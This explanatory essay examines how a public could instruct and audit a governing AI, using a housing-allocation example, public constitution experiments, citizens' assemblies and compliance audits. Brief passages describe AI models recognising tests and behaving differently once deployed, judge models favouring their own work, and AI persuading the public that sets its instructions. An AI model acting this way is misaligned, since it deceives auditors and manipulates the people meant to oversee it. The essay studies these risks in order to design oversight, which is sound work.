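| How much each principle counts | Treated all principles alike | Being friendly counts as much as not endorsing torture |
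| Which prompts to train on | Used the same harmful prompts for both models | Some of the public's principles may seldom have mattered |

Somebody has to make most of these choices, and the researchers made several in ways that limited their own influence. They published the votes so that others could try different choices. They doubt that their opening statements affected the outcome much, given how many statements people added. The cut-off and the equal weights seem more serious because they affect every principle on the list. A city could have asked residents about both, for example by letting them mark a few principles as absolute or say how much agreement a rule should need.

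### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave their views on the models' behaviour. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Participants ranked answers to between 5 and 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the rules. Each prompt had four possible answers, which they ranked from best to worst, explaining their rankings. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

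The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, which is not the same as strong public approval. OpenAI points out that the ranker may have agreed with people partly because it had already learned from data about human preferences. The company also chose the prompts. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

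OpenAI tried two ways of finding rule changes that would close these gaps. In the first, a language model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported each change. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every answer if there were far more participants.

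The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not:

- **Political content for a broad audience: adopted.** The old rule already allowed general persuasive content. The new wording makes clear that this applies whatever the topic, candidate or party.
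- **Political content tailored to particular people: refused.** Many participants wanted more of it, but OpenAI feared political targeting of individuals on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults: deferred.** A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October contains the new political wording and still restricts tailored persuasion and erotica. There may have been other changes, but the political wording mostly clarified an existing rule. OpenAI did not adopt the two requests on those restricted subjects, which would have changed the models' behaviour more.

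OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored persuasion. In an example from the October rules, a father of two daughters asks the AI to change his mind about a candidate. The AI gives him general arguments rather than ones designed for him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Somebody who ranks four answers to the father's question sees only whether he gets good help, not what would happen if a campaign sent the same request about a million voters. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also bans individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out.

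But OpenAI did not take this problem back to the participants, and it never showed them its final proposals. It admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can suggest changes to the rules, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company reports that public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

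### Turning reasons into scores

Participants in the same study also wrote down what a good answer should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published these criteria as a dataset and showed how to turn them into a numerical score.

For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the AI should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this), and could add and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

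points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The researchers add up the points and divide by the highest total an answer could get. Because they use the fourth root of the number of raters, each extra rater adds less to a criterion's points. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, even though nobody else saw it. This helps preserve unusual views, but in the housing city it would let one determined landlord match 16 moderately concerned tenants.

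The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the AI should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset therefore keeps only the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, up to four per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

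Researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, using new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's overall preference in about 75% of pairs. They are therefore a fair guide to a group's preferences but a poor one to any single member's.

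With a list of criteria, researchers can also see why one answer ranks above another. If some people object to a criterion, researchers can remove it and check whether the ranking changes. A reward model trained only on people's choices has no such list.

### What a government could take from both

Anthropic's participants wrote general rules without seeing how a model would apply them, while OpenAI's participants judged concrete answers and were never shown the rules derived from their judgements. People can give different answers when asked about general rules than when asked about concrete cases, as the food charity's volunteers found. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to go back to participants to settle what they meant. A city could do both, and let residents vote on the final wording after seeing its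 effects.

The two companies also used the results differently. One used the public's principles to train an entire experimental model. OpenAI's participants had less influence on the rules, but those rules apply to products that people use every day.

Governments can also take principles from the law. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces the newly written constitution with existing legal provisions and has a language model criticise and revise its answers to fit them. In a democracy, elected lawmakers make these rules, and courts already know how to interpret them. But the method is designed to make a language model's answers less harmful, and laws often leave the hardest choices open. For example, a housing law could require councils to favour both sick people and overcrowded families without setting how much each should count.

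*Living constitutions* (2026) is closer to the case of a governing AI. It proposes that countries developing their own "sovereign" AI models draft a constitution with people of diverse views, then repeatedly test it, criticise the results and revise it. It argues that this would have a democratic legitimacy that commercial developers can't claim. This argument holds only where citizens can vote out the government, which residents of the UAE, for example, cannot do. Repeated testing would help under any government, because people often notice what a rule is missing only when they see it applied.

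### One housing rule, encoded twice

The ten-year limit shows what each form of encoding loses. Under the city's first set of weights, the woman on dialysis comes first with 26 points, and the man who has waited eleven years has 17. If engineers gave a ten-point bonus to everyone who has waited more than ten years, the man would have 27 points and get the flat.

But if the woman's medical need were 9 instead of 8, she would score 29, and he would go on waiting. The bonus makes long waits less likely without ruling them out. A strict limit would put everyone past ten years ahead of everyone else, so a healthy man who had waited ten years and a day would get a flat before a woman who might die without one. Residents who agreed that nobody should wait more than ten years may not have intended that, and their votes on the sentence don't show whether they would prefer the bonus or the strict limit.

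The formula also leaves out the reason for the rule. Residents may have felt that the city should not forget people. If so, a man who has turned down five suitable flats has a weaker claim, but the formula counts his years of waiting like anyone else's until someone adds a factor for refusals.

The rule could be written in the style of the public's constitution: "Choose the allocation that is least likely to leave any household waiting more than ten years." An AI that read the applicants' files could take account of the five refusals, even if nobody had planned for them, and recognise that the woman cannot safely wait.

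This flexibility has drawbacks. The sentence doesn't specify how ill someone must be to go ahead of a person who has passed the limit, so the AI would have to decide, and a software update could change its decision even if the rule stayed the same. Two people in the same position might get different results because one wrote a better letter. Applicants could no longer work out their own scores or easily prove that the AI had made a mistake.

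The template also changes the meaning. Residents wanted a limit, but the words "least likely" turn it into an aim the AI weighs against others. This distorts a prohibition more than it distorts a principle about friendliness. For example, "Choose the allocation that takes the least account of ethnic origin" would still allow the AI to take some account of it.

The city would probably do best to use both forms. Software could keep ethnic origin out of the data, the formula could rank ordinary cases, and a written principle could help the AI find unusual ones and send them to an official. The Model Spec has a similar structure, with hard rules that nobody can override and defaults that users can change. An order of priority like that settles some of the conflicts that the public's 75 principles left open. Neither form helps if 150 households pass the ten-year mark in a year when only 100 flats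 become free. The city would then have to build more homes or ask residents which part of their rule to give up.

### Why a housing AI may be harder to instruct

The chatbot experiments found a lot of agreement. For the typical statement in the 2023 consultation, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. But nobody loses out if a chatbot is honest with everyone, whereas a housing rule always leaves some people worse off, and they may organise against it. The consensus score would then remove many of the rules that matter most and keep the ones that hardly affect who gets a home.

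A city can't give each applicant a personal version of the housing rules, whereas people who dislike a chatbot's default behaviour can often change it or use another product. OpenAI, for example, expects to serve people with different values partly through personalisation, and may one day offer several sets of defaults.

The tests also covered single answers, which a rater can read and compare in a minute. But a housing AI, like the food charity's dispatchers, could make a defensible choice every time and still leave one neighbourhood with almost nothing. The bias test doesn't measure this either, since a model can avoid stereotypes and still use a formula that disadvantages a group.

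Finally, developers can't yet make a language model follow written rules reliably. OpenAI says that its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and can teach a model the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, and the highest average score on the developer's own rules was 84%. Newer models may do better, but a simple housing formula applies its weights correctly every time unless the software or data is faulty. A city that replaced the formula with a language model would gain judgement in unusual cases, but it could no longer be sure that its rules were applied correctly in the rest.

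## Which institutions could carry the public's instructions to the AI?

Even if residents of the housing city agree on a ten-year limit and engineers know how to encode it, the limit has no effect unless somebody has the authority to change the AI. The city needs a body to set the question, one to certify the answer and one that can make the AI's operator carry it out. Amsterdam's Participation Council could do none of these things when it opposed the city's welfare model.

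### Dials in Chilean living rooms

Project Cyberfolk, an early plan to connect a whole public to its government's computers, came from Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising the country's main industries and needed help managing them. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, Stafford Beer received a letter from Chile in July 1971. Beer was a British expert in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. He then helped design Cybersyn, a computer system for running the nationalised firms, to which Cyberfolk was the counterpart for citizens.

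Beer hoped to put meters in a representative sample of homes so that people could react to televised political speeches as they watched, according to iRevolutions' *Project Cybersyn* (2009). In the writer Evgeny Morozov's description, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, the user moved a pointer on a dial that ran from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The television networks would carry the readings back to the government, which could see the nation's total happiness at any moment.

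Beer built a device, but there is little sign that any household used one. Chile never completed Cybersyn itself, and a military coup ended Allende's government in 1973 (Medina, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, 2011). In an earlier article, Medina reports that Beer said the industrial system worked in real time, although firms sent their data only once a day.

Even if the meters had worked, the government would not have learned much from them. If half the dials in the housing city moved towards misery during a councillor's speech about flats, she would not know whether people disliked the ten-year limit, its exceptions or the councillor herself. People could also react only to the subject she had chosen.

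The industrial side of Cybersyn had a more useful idea. When a firm's figures left their normal range, its manager was to receive an alert and a fixed time to solve the problem. The alert would go to the next level of management only if he failed. The housing city could handle complaints the same way. If appeals from one district suddenly doubled, the housing office would have a month to explain or correct the cause before the matter went automatically to the council. But the engineer who led the Chilean programmers told Medina that, in practice, his office sent results straight to the central control room without alerting the managers.

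### Advice and authority

Even if Cyberfolk had worked, the government could have ignored the dials. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much of a decision an authority hands over to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of driving automation, in which control passes from the driver to the car. For the housing weights, it would look like this:

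| Level | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|
| L0 | The housing office sets them alone |
| L1 | Residents give advice when the office asks for it, on a question the office chose |
| L2 | Residents produce finished weights, which take effect unless the office vetoes them under rules it set beforehand |
| L3 | The residents' weights bind the office, as long as they are feasible |
| L4 | A set event, such as three years passing, automatically starts a binding process |
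| L5 | Residents' institutions also decide when and how such processes run, and check one another |

At L3 the office has to accept the answer, but it can avoid an unwelcome one by not asking. L4 removes that option. The feasibility condition is another possible loophole, because an office that judges what is feasible still has something close to a veto.

Most public participation in AI has been near the bottom of this scale. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined 80 research papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. Most projects asked participants about separate details and did not let them make the key decisions. Researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Ovadya and colleagues judge that Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached L1, and note that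 the company later used one of the public's principles in a model it released. The experiment could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for editing, accepting and rejecting principles.

A high level does not make a process democratic, and if the process is poor, a higher level only binds the authority to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, while its advice on general policy is only L1. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself legally and technically, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

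The paper argues that the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Public housing decisions clearly meet these conditions. But the paper does not test whether decisions improve as the level rises.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson would let the public decide what a government should achieve, but not how. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) argues that democracies often fail to pool information and that speculative markets are very good at it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its use. The government would then adopt the policies that speculators expected to raise national welfare. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wanted to keep the way democracy judges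 values and change only how it estimates facts.

Suppose the housing city's council defines a housing score from 0 to 100. Traders can buy a contract that pays £1 for every point of the score in five years if the city adopts the ten-year limit. Another contract pays the same if the city keeps its current rules. If the contract for the limit trades at £62 and the other at £58, traders expect the limit to raise the score by four points, so the city adopts it. Trades in the other contract are void, and buyers get their money back. If the score turns out to be 55, anyone who paid £62 loses £7, which gives traders a reason to forecast carefully.

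Hanson gives the forecasting to speculators, but a governing AI could in principle do it instead. The council would define the score, and the AI would look for the rules most likely to raise it. The United Kingdom already divides monetary policy in a similar way. The Treasury sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. Unlike speculators, an AI loses no money when it is wrong, so the council would have to compare its forecasts with results for some years before relying on them.

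A single score would still need weights for illness, overcrowding and waiting time, and it could reward the wrong policies. If it included the average wait, the city could improve the score by housing many easy cases quickly and leaving a few people on the list for decades. Any prohibitions would need a separate law, because the score measures only results.

The plan also assumes that people can tell afterwards which policies succeeded. Reasonably Polymorphic's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a review of Hanson's paper, lists among the plan's premises that people can judge in hindsight which nations did better than others. That is plausible when comparing rich and poor countries, but much less so when comparing two ways of sharing out 100 flats, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about which was better.

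On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, voters would have binding power over the aims, and regular elections would renew it automatically, which suggests L4. Voters' power over policies would be L0, since a market gives more influence to people who can bet more. No government is known to have adopted the plan, though Hanson mentions interest in using it to run blockchain organisations.

### A constitution that citizens ratify

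The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would let citizens write the principles that an AI learns. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that every highly capable model in a country should train on a constitution that the public helped to write, whether a government or a company runs the model. The process would have four stages:

1. Schools, workshops and public campaigns explain AI and the idea of a constitution for it.
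2. Anyone can contribute proposals and concerns at hearings or online.
3. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups drafts the text, largely in private so that they can speak frankly and compromise.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, either in a referendum or through an elected body.

Ratification would fill a gap in Anthropic's experiment, whose participants never voted on the finished list, but a failed vote could waste the earlier work. Starting in 2004, 160 randomly chosen citizens in British Columbia spent months designing a new voting system, but their proposal fell just short of the 60% it needed in a referendum, according to *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Voters on an AI constitution would likewise have to accept or reject the whole text, including compromises that the drafters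 made in private.

Abiri adds an "AI Court" to settle what the principles mean. Suppose the housing AI gives low priority to a woman fleeing a violent partner. She could sue, and the court might rule that the AI had violated a principle about protecting people in danger. The ruling would join a public collection of precedents, which developers would use to train later models. But developers can't constantly retrain models already in use, as Abiri acknowledges, so the AI might treat the next woman the same way. The city would also need a faster remedy, such as an ordinary court that could order the housing office to find her a home.

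Abiri calls the plan a thought experiment. It assumes that constitutional training works as developers claim. He also expects multinational companies to resist adapting their models to each country, and small countries to struggle with enforcement. In the United States, a court might find that a compulsory constitution forces companies to express the government's views. These problems matter less if a government trains its own AI, but a small country that buys a model from abroad would still have little power over the supplier.

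If ratified, the constitution would bind developers at L3. The court would resemble L4 because a complaint would automatically start a binding process, but judges, like Meta's board, are not a cross-section of the public.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) puts more emphasis on institutions that people already know. Abiri argues that important rules for AI should come from bodies that a country treats as authoritative, that the public should get reasons in a form it finds credible, and that anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. For the housing city, that would mean a public rulebook, a record of every change to it, short letters explaining decisions, and published deadlines for appeals. Abiri relies on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them. No government has tested all these measures together,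 but most are familiar and a city could introduce them one at a time.

### A permanent citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies usually give their recommendations to officials and then dissolve. Paris has a permanent one, and in July 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted. In the collection by Barry and colleagues, Claudia Chwalisz calls this the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly.

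The assembly's members started with 43 ideas. In three meetings with politicians and civil servants, they worked out what the city was already doing, which ideas they could combine and which were feasible, and turned the ideas into 20 measures. The members approved the text unanimously before the council debated it and voted. Opposition parties were invited to every plenary session. The council's rules have defined the assembly's role since 2021, so a new majority can't simply ignore it.

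This seems to be the most useful precedent for a housing AI, because the citizens produced a text that officials could apply. The bill was still formally advice, since the council could have rejected it for any reason, whereas at L2 it would have taken effect by default. It is hard to know how freely the citizens gave up or merged their ideas, because officials know the administration far better than people drawn by lot and can make an inconvenient proposal sound impossible. Chwalisz, who heads an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, relies largely on the Paris assembly's secretary general for her account.

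A housing AI is more technical than most subjects that assemblies discuss, but Canada's experience suggests that assemblies could still address it. Between 2020 and 2022, 90 randomly chosen Canadians spent an average of about 67 hours each on how to regulate digital platforms. None of them was an expert in digital policy at the start. They questioned researchers and lawyers, called for a national regulator and stronger oversight of the algorithms that spread content, and unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations. Peter MacLeod, who chaired the assemblies, reports this in the same collection. The recommendations were advisory, and neither the Canadian assemblies nor the Paris assembly gave instructions to an AI.

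A standing assembly with a mandate over the housing AI could meet every year and begin by reviewing the previous year's allocations. If the ten-year limit had left sick people waiting, members could propose an exception and ask the housing office to calculate who would have received a flat under it. New members would bring fresh views, and the permanent staff would remember why an earlier assembly had chosen the limit. The city might want to save money by filling some seats with computer models of residents, but Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels argue against such simulations in another essay in the collection, because a good policy is no substitute for people's involvement in making it.

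### Setting the objective by law

Any of these bodies would need a law, or at least a binding rule like the one in Paris, to have lasting power. A legislature can also set the AI's objectives itself. England already governs human housing officers this way. The Housing Act 1996 requires councils to give "reasonable preference" to several groups, including people in overcrowded homes and people who need to move on medical grounds. Each council must set out its priorities in a scheme and allocate homes only according to that scheme.

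An AI could work under a similar law. Parliament would list the claims that count and the things the AI must never consider, the council would vote on the weights, and the AI would apply them. Citizens could vote out the people who made these choices, and a court could check whether the housing office had followed the law.

But a statute can stop controlling an AI even if no one repeals it. Abiri cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that government agencies can bypass public participation when they automate. An agency that would otherwise have to publish a new rule and invite comments can change its decisions by updating a model. To prevent this, the law could treat any new weight, or any update that noticeably changes who gets a flat, as a rule change that needs the council's approval. The housing office might need to correct a dangerous fault at once, so the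 law could let it act without approval for, say, 60 days.

Ovadya and colleagues don't place legislatures on their scale, and a legislature's level depends on whose power we consider. A statute binds the housing office, which suggests L3, or L4 if the law requires a new vote on the weights every three years. But a resident who wants a different weight for waiting time can only write to her councillor and vote against him later, which seems closer to L1. If citizens can't elect the people who make the law, a statute leaves them at L0.

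### What each design offers

The levels in this comparison are approximate, because only a few of the designs have worked examples.

| Design | Who speaks | What they decide | How binding | When it is renewed | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household meters | A sample of homes | Nothing; they show approval or displeasure | L1 at most | Constantly | Beer built a device, with no known use in homes |
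| Votes on values, bets on policies | Voters and traders | Voters choose the aims through representatives, and traders the policies | L4 for aims, L0 for policies | At elections | No known government |
| Public AI constitution | Anyone during consultation, then voters or their representatives | Principles for training AI | L3 | Through new court rulings and revisions | No, it is a thought experiment |
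| Standing assembly | Residents drawn by lot | Draft rules | L1, close to L2 in Paris | With each new group of members | Yes, on homelessness in Paris |
| Legislature | Elected representatives | Objectives, prohibitions and who runs the AI | L3 or L4 for the agency | When the law changes or sets a deadline | Yes, for human officials |

A city could combine the last two. A law would contain the prohibitions and require an assembly to draft sets of weights every three years for all residents to vote on. The election authority would certify the result, and the housing office would have to install the winning set within a month unless a court agreed that this was not feasible. That would put the weights at L4 without asking every resident to study the details. The process would be slow and fairly expensive, so the city should keep it for decisions as important as who gets a home.

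Even this arrangement fails if the city doesn't control the software. An official can type the three numbers into the simple formula, but if the AI runs on a company's technology, as Albania's Diella does, the city may only be able to ask the supplier to carry out the residents' vote. Before holding a vote, the city would need a contract that lets it keep a fixed version of the model, refuse updates it has not tested and move its rules and data to another supplier.

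## How would the public find out whether the AI obeyed?

Suppose the housing city signs such a contract, residents vote for the ten-year limit, and the housing office announces that the AI now follows it. Residents can read the rule on the city's website, but it doesn't show them who got last month's flats. The office may have installed the rule badly, or the supplier's next update may weaken it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by rewriting their published rules and leaving the AI's behaviour as it was. If residents can't check for this, their vote may change the published rule without changing what the AI does.

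### Judging behaviour instead of code

The city could publish the AI's source code, which would be enough for the simple formula. But Rahwan argues that the code of a modern AI reveals little about its behaviour, since discrimination often arises from the interaction between the code and the data. He points out that societies regulate people by observing what they do and comparing it with a standard, not by examining their brains, and he wants them to judge algorithms the same way.

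Outsiders can sometimes check how a system behaves without anyone's permission. Rahwan gives the example of Latanya Sweeney, who showed that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up adverts suggesting that the person had an arrest record.

He also imagines professional "algorithm auditors", who would give a system real or invented cases and check its answers against a standard. To test the ban on considering ethnic origin, an auditor could write 500 pairs of housing applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair has a foreign-sounding surname. Suppose the AI treats both applicants alike in 480 pairs, and ranks the applicants with foreign-sounding surnames lower in 16 and higher in 4. If surnames made no systematic difference, a split this unfavourable to them or worse would occur only about six times in a thousand. The auditor would have good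 evidence of a violation even if nobody could find its cause in the software.

Rahwan fears that a driverless car could recognise such a test because the simulation contains suspiciously many moral dilemmas. Volkswagen has already sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so an AI could pass an audit and then behave differently once deployed. Auditors therefore need to monitor its real decisions too.

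In the city housing example, an auditor could draw real files at random each month, after the flats have been allocated, and work out what the rules required in each case. She would also need the full waiting list, because tests with invented applicants can't show how many households have waited more than ten years.

People can't watch every decision of an AI that makes thousands a day. Rahwan discusses a proposal by Amitai and Oren Etzioni for "oversight programs", which would monitor and audit other AI programs while they operate. He compares them to spam filters, and imagines one that measures the bias of a news filter and raises an alarm when the bias passes a certain level. The housing city could have a program add up allocations by district every night and alert the auditor if one district's share suddenly halved. Somebody would still have to choose the alarm level, and the city should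 not buy the program from the company that supplies the AI.

### An audit of chatbots against their own rules

Researchers have tried automated checking mostly on chatbots. *SpecEval*, the audit in which the best model scored 84%, works like this:

1. A language model writes prompts that test a particular rule, and the researchers keep 20 for each rule.
2. The model under audit answers them.
3. A judge model reads the rule and each answer, and decides whether the answer complies.

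The researchers collected 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned them into 2,360 prompts, and tested 16 models from six developers. Their main measure, "three-way consistency", is the share of answers that comply with a developer's rules when the developer's own model both writes and judges them. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

The researchers present this as a minimum that every developer should meet. A low score shows that the rules, answers and judgements don't fit together, but not which of them is at fault. A high score can also be misleading, because a model may misread a rule in the same way when it answers and when it judges. Google's low score may be partly unfair, because its rules come from a 2022 research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. The figures don't measure how often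 models break rules in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers.

A judge model can be wrong about whether an AI obeyed. For example, an OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only general advice with a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. The researchers blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. A judge model might likewise mark the housing AI as disobedient for giving a flat to a dying woman before a man just past the ten-year limit. The city should therefore publish some of the disputed cases along with the compliance score.

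### Who checks the judge?

OpenAI has since published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested six of the company's models on 596 prompts covering every part of its rules on text conversations. Compliance was 72% for the oldest model, GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur. Most of the prompts are also simple, everyday requests, and the audit leaves out the long tasks with real consequences that a governing AI would carry out. Anthropic (2026) has tested its own and other companies' models for serious misbehaviour in simulations closer to such work.

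GPT-5 Thinking got the best score in OpenAI's audit, but it also graded the answers, including its own. That may be a coincidence. Researchers reviewed every prompt and checked the grading instructions against human judgements of sample answers. Still, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who had produced it. Without labels, the models no longer favoured their own work. They were judging sets of constraints for stories, so the result may not apply to judging obedience, but an auditor can hide the models' names with almost no effort.

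The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models from different companies judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's rules when values conflicted. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. In the scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time when failure was decided by a majority of the judges. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. The judges often disagreed because they interpreted the rules differently, and some of the rules contradicted each other.

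An audit can therefore reveal problems in the public's instructions as well as in the AI. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes sending a case to a person when judge models disagree, instead of averaging their scores. In the housing city, a series of such cases would be a good reason to ask residents what they meant.

Adding more judge models doesn't help if they all share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. An AI that describes itself as fair might get good marks for fairness from other AIs and poor ones from people. Human auditors should judge at least a random sample of cases without seeing the judge models' ratings.

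Auditors also need access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI developers lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would withstand deception. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the safety frameworks of leading companies sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The city in the housing example could avoid both problems by having its auditor report to the council and letting her see every file. The housing office should not be able to dismiss her.

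### What citizens can see today

Citizens can't ask for an audit of an algorithm they have never heard of. The United Kingdom requires central government departments to publish records of how and why they use algorithmic tools, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The public repository of these records held 59 in May 2025, 53 of them added within a year, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* on the OECD's AI website. By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified that March. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to the departments, and outsiders can't tell how many tools the departments overlooked.

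The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages local councils, which allocate social housing in England, to publish records about their algorithms. Public bodies may also withhold information that could harm commercial interests or help people game a process. A housing office could cite both reasons for keeping its weights and test results secret, though they would be hard to defend if residents had voted for the weights.

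Some cities have their own registers of AI tools, including Amsterdam and Helsinki, which opened theirs in 2020. Residents can use a register to look up what a tool is for, but they would need the results of its decisions to know whether it followed the rules.

The UK government also has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026. Its chair, Tennison (2026), writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that the panel is a pilot and can't provide assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly or represent all the communities affected. She also reports that public bodies often lack examples of questions answered well, which makes it hard to test language models. A housing office could start collecting such examples from old applications that experienced officers handled carefully.

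The United States discloses far more uses of AI. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But the list leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, without any major change in how it used AI.

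Agencies can also remove information from their entries. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that US Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not "high-impact", gave no reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. Critics could point to the deletion because they had the earlier version, so a register should keep its old entries. In Australia, the unofficial website APS AI Tracker keeps old versions of government agencies' statements about AI. Its page *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* shows when that department added a commitment that AI must not make the final decision on government advice and services.

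The European Union's AI Act goes further for public services. It treats AI as high-risk when authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, and its preamble mentions housing assistance. An authority will have to register its use of such a system, assess the effects on fundamental rights, and tell people that an AI is involved in decisions about them. The EU has postponed these duties, along with the one on human oversight, to 2 December 2027.

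The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Under the housing formula, an applicant could be told that she scored 26 points and the flat went to a household with 29. She could check this and, if necessary, appeal. A language model could write her a more sympathetic letter, but the reasons in it might not be what determined the result.

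Appeals alone are a poor way to find a general fault, because they come mainly from people who have the time and confidence to complain. If the housing office corrects only their cases, it may leave the same mistake in hundreds of others. The office could publish how many appeals succeed in each district, and the auditor could then check similar cases in which nobody appealed.

### When the AI changes what people want

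An audit compares the AI's behaviour with what the public asked for, so it could find perfect compliance even if the AI had persuaded the public to make those requests. Suppose the housing AI also runs an assistant that answers residents' questions, as the UAE's Mira is supposed to do. Many residents would probably ask it about the ten-year limit before voting, and its answers could influence the instructions it is given.

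*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong such influence can be. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

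| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

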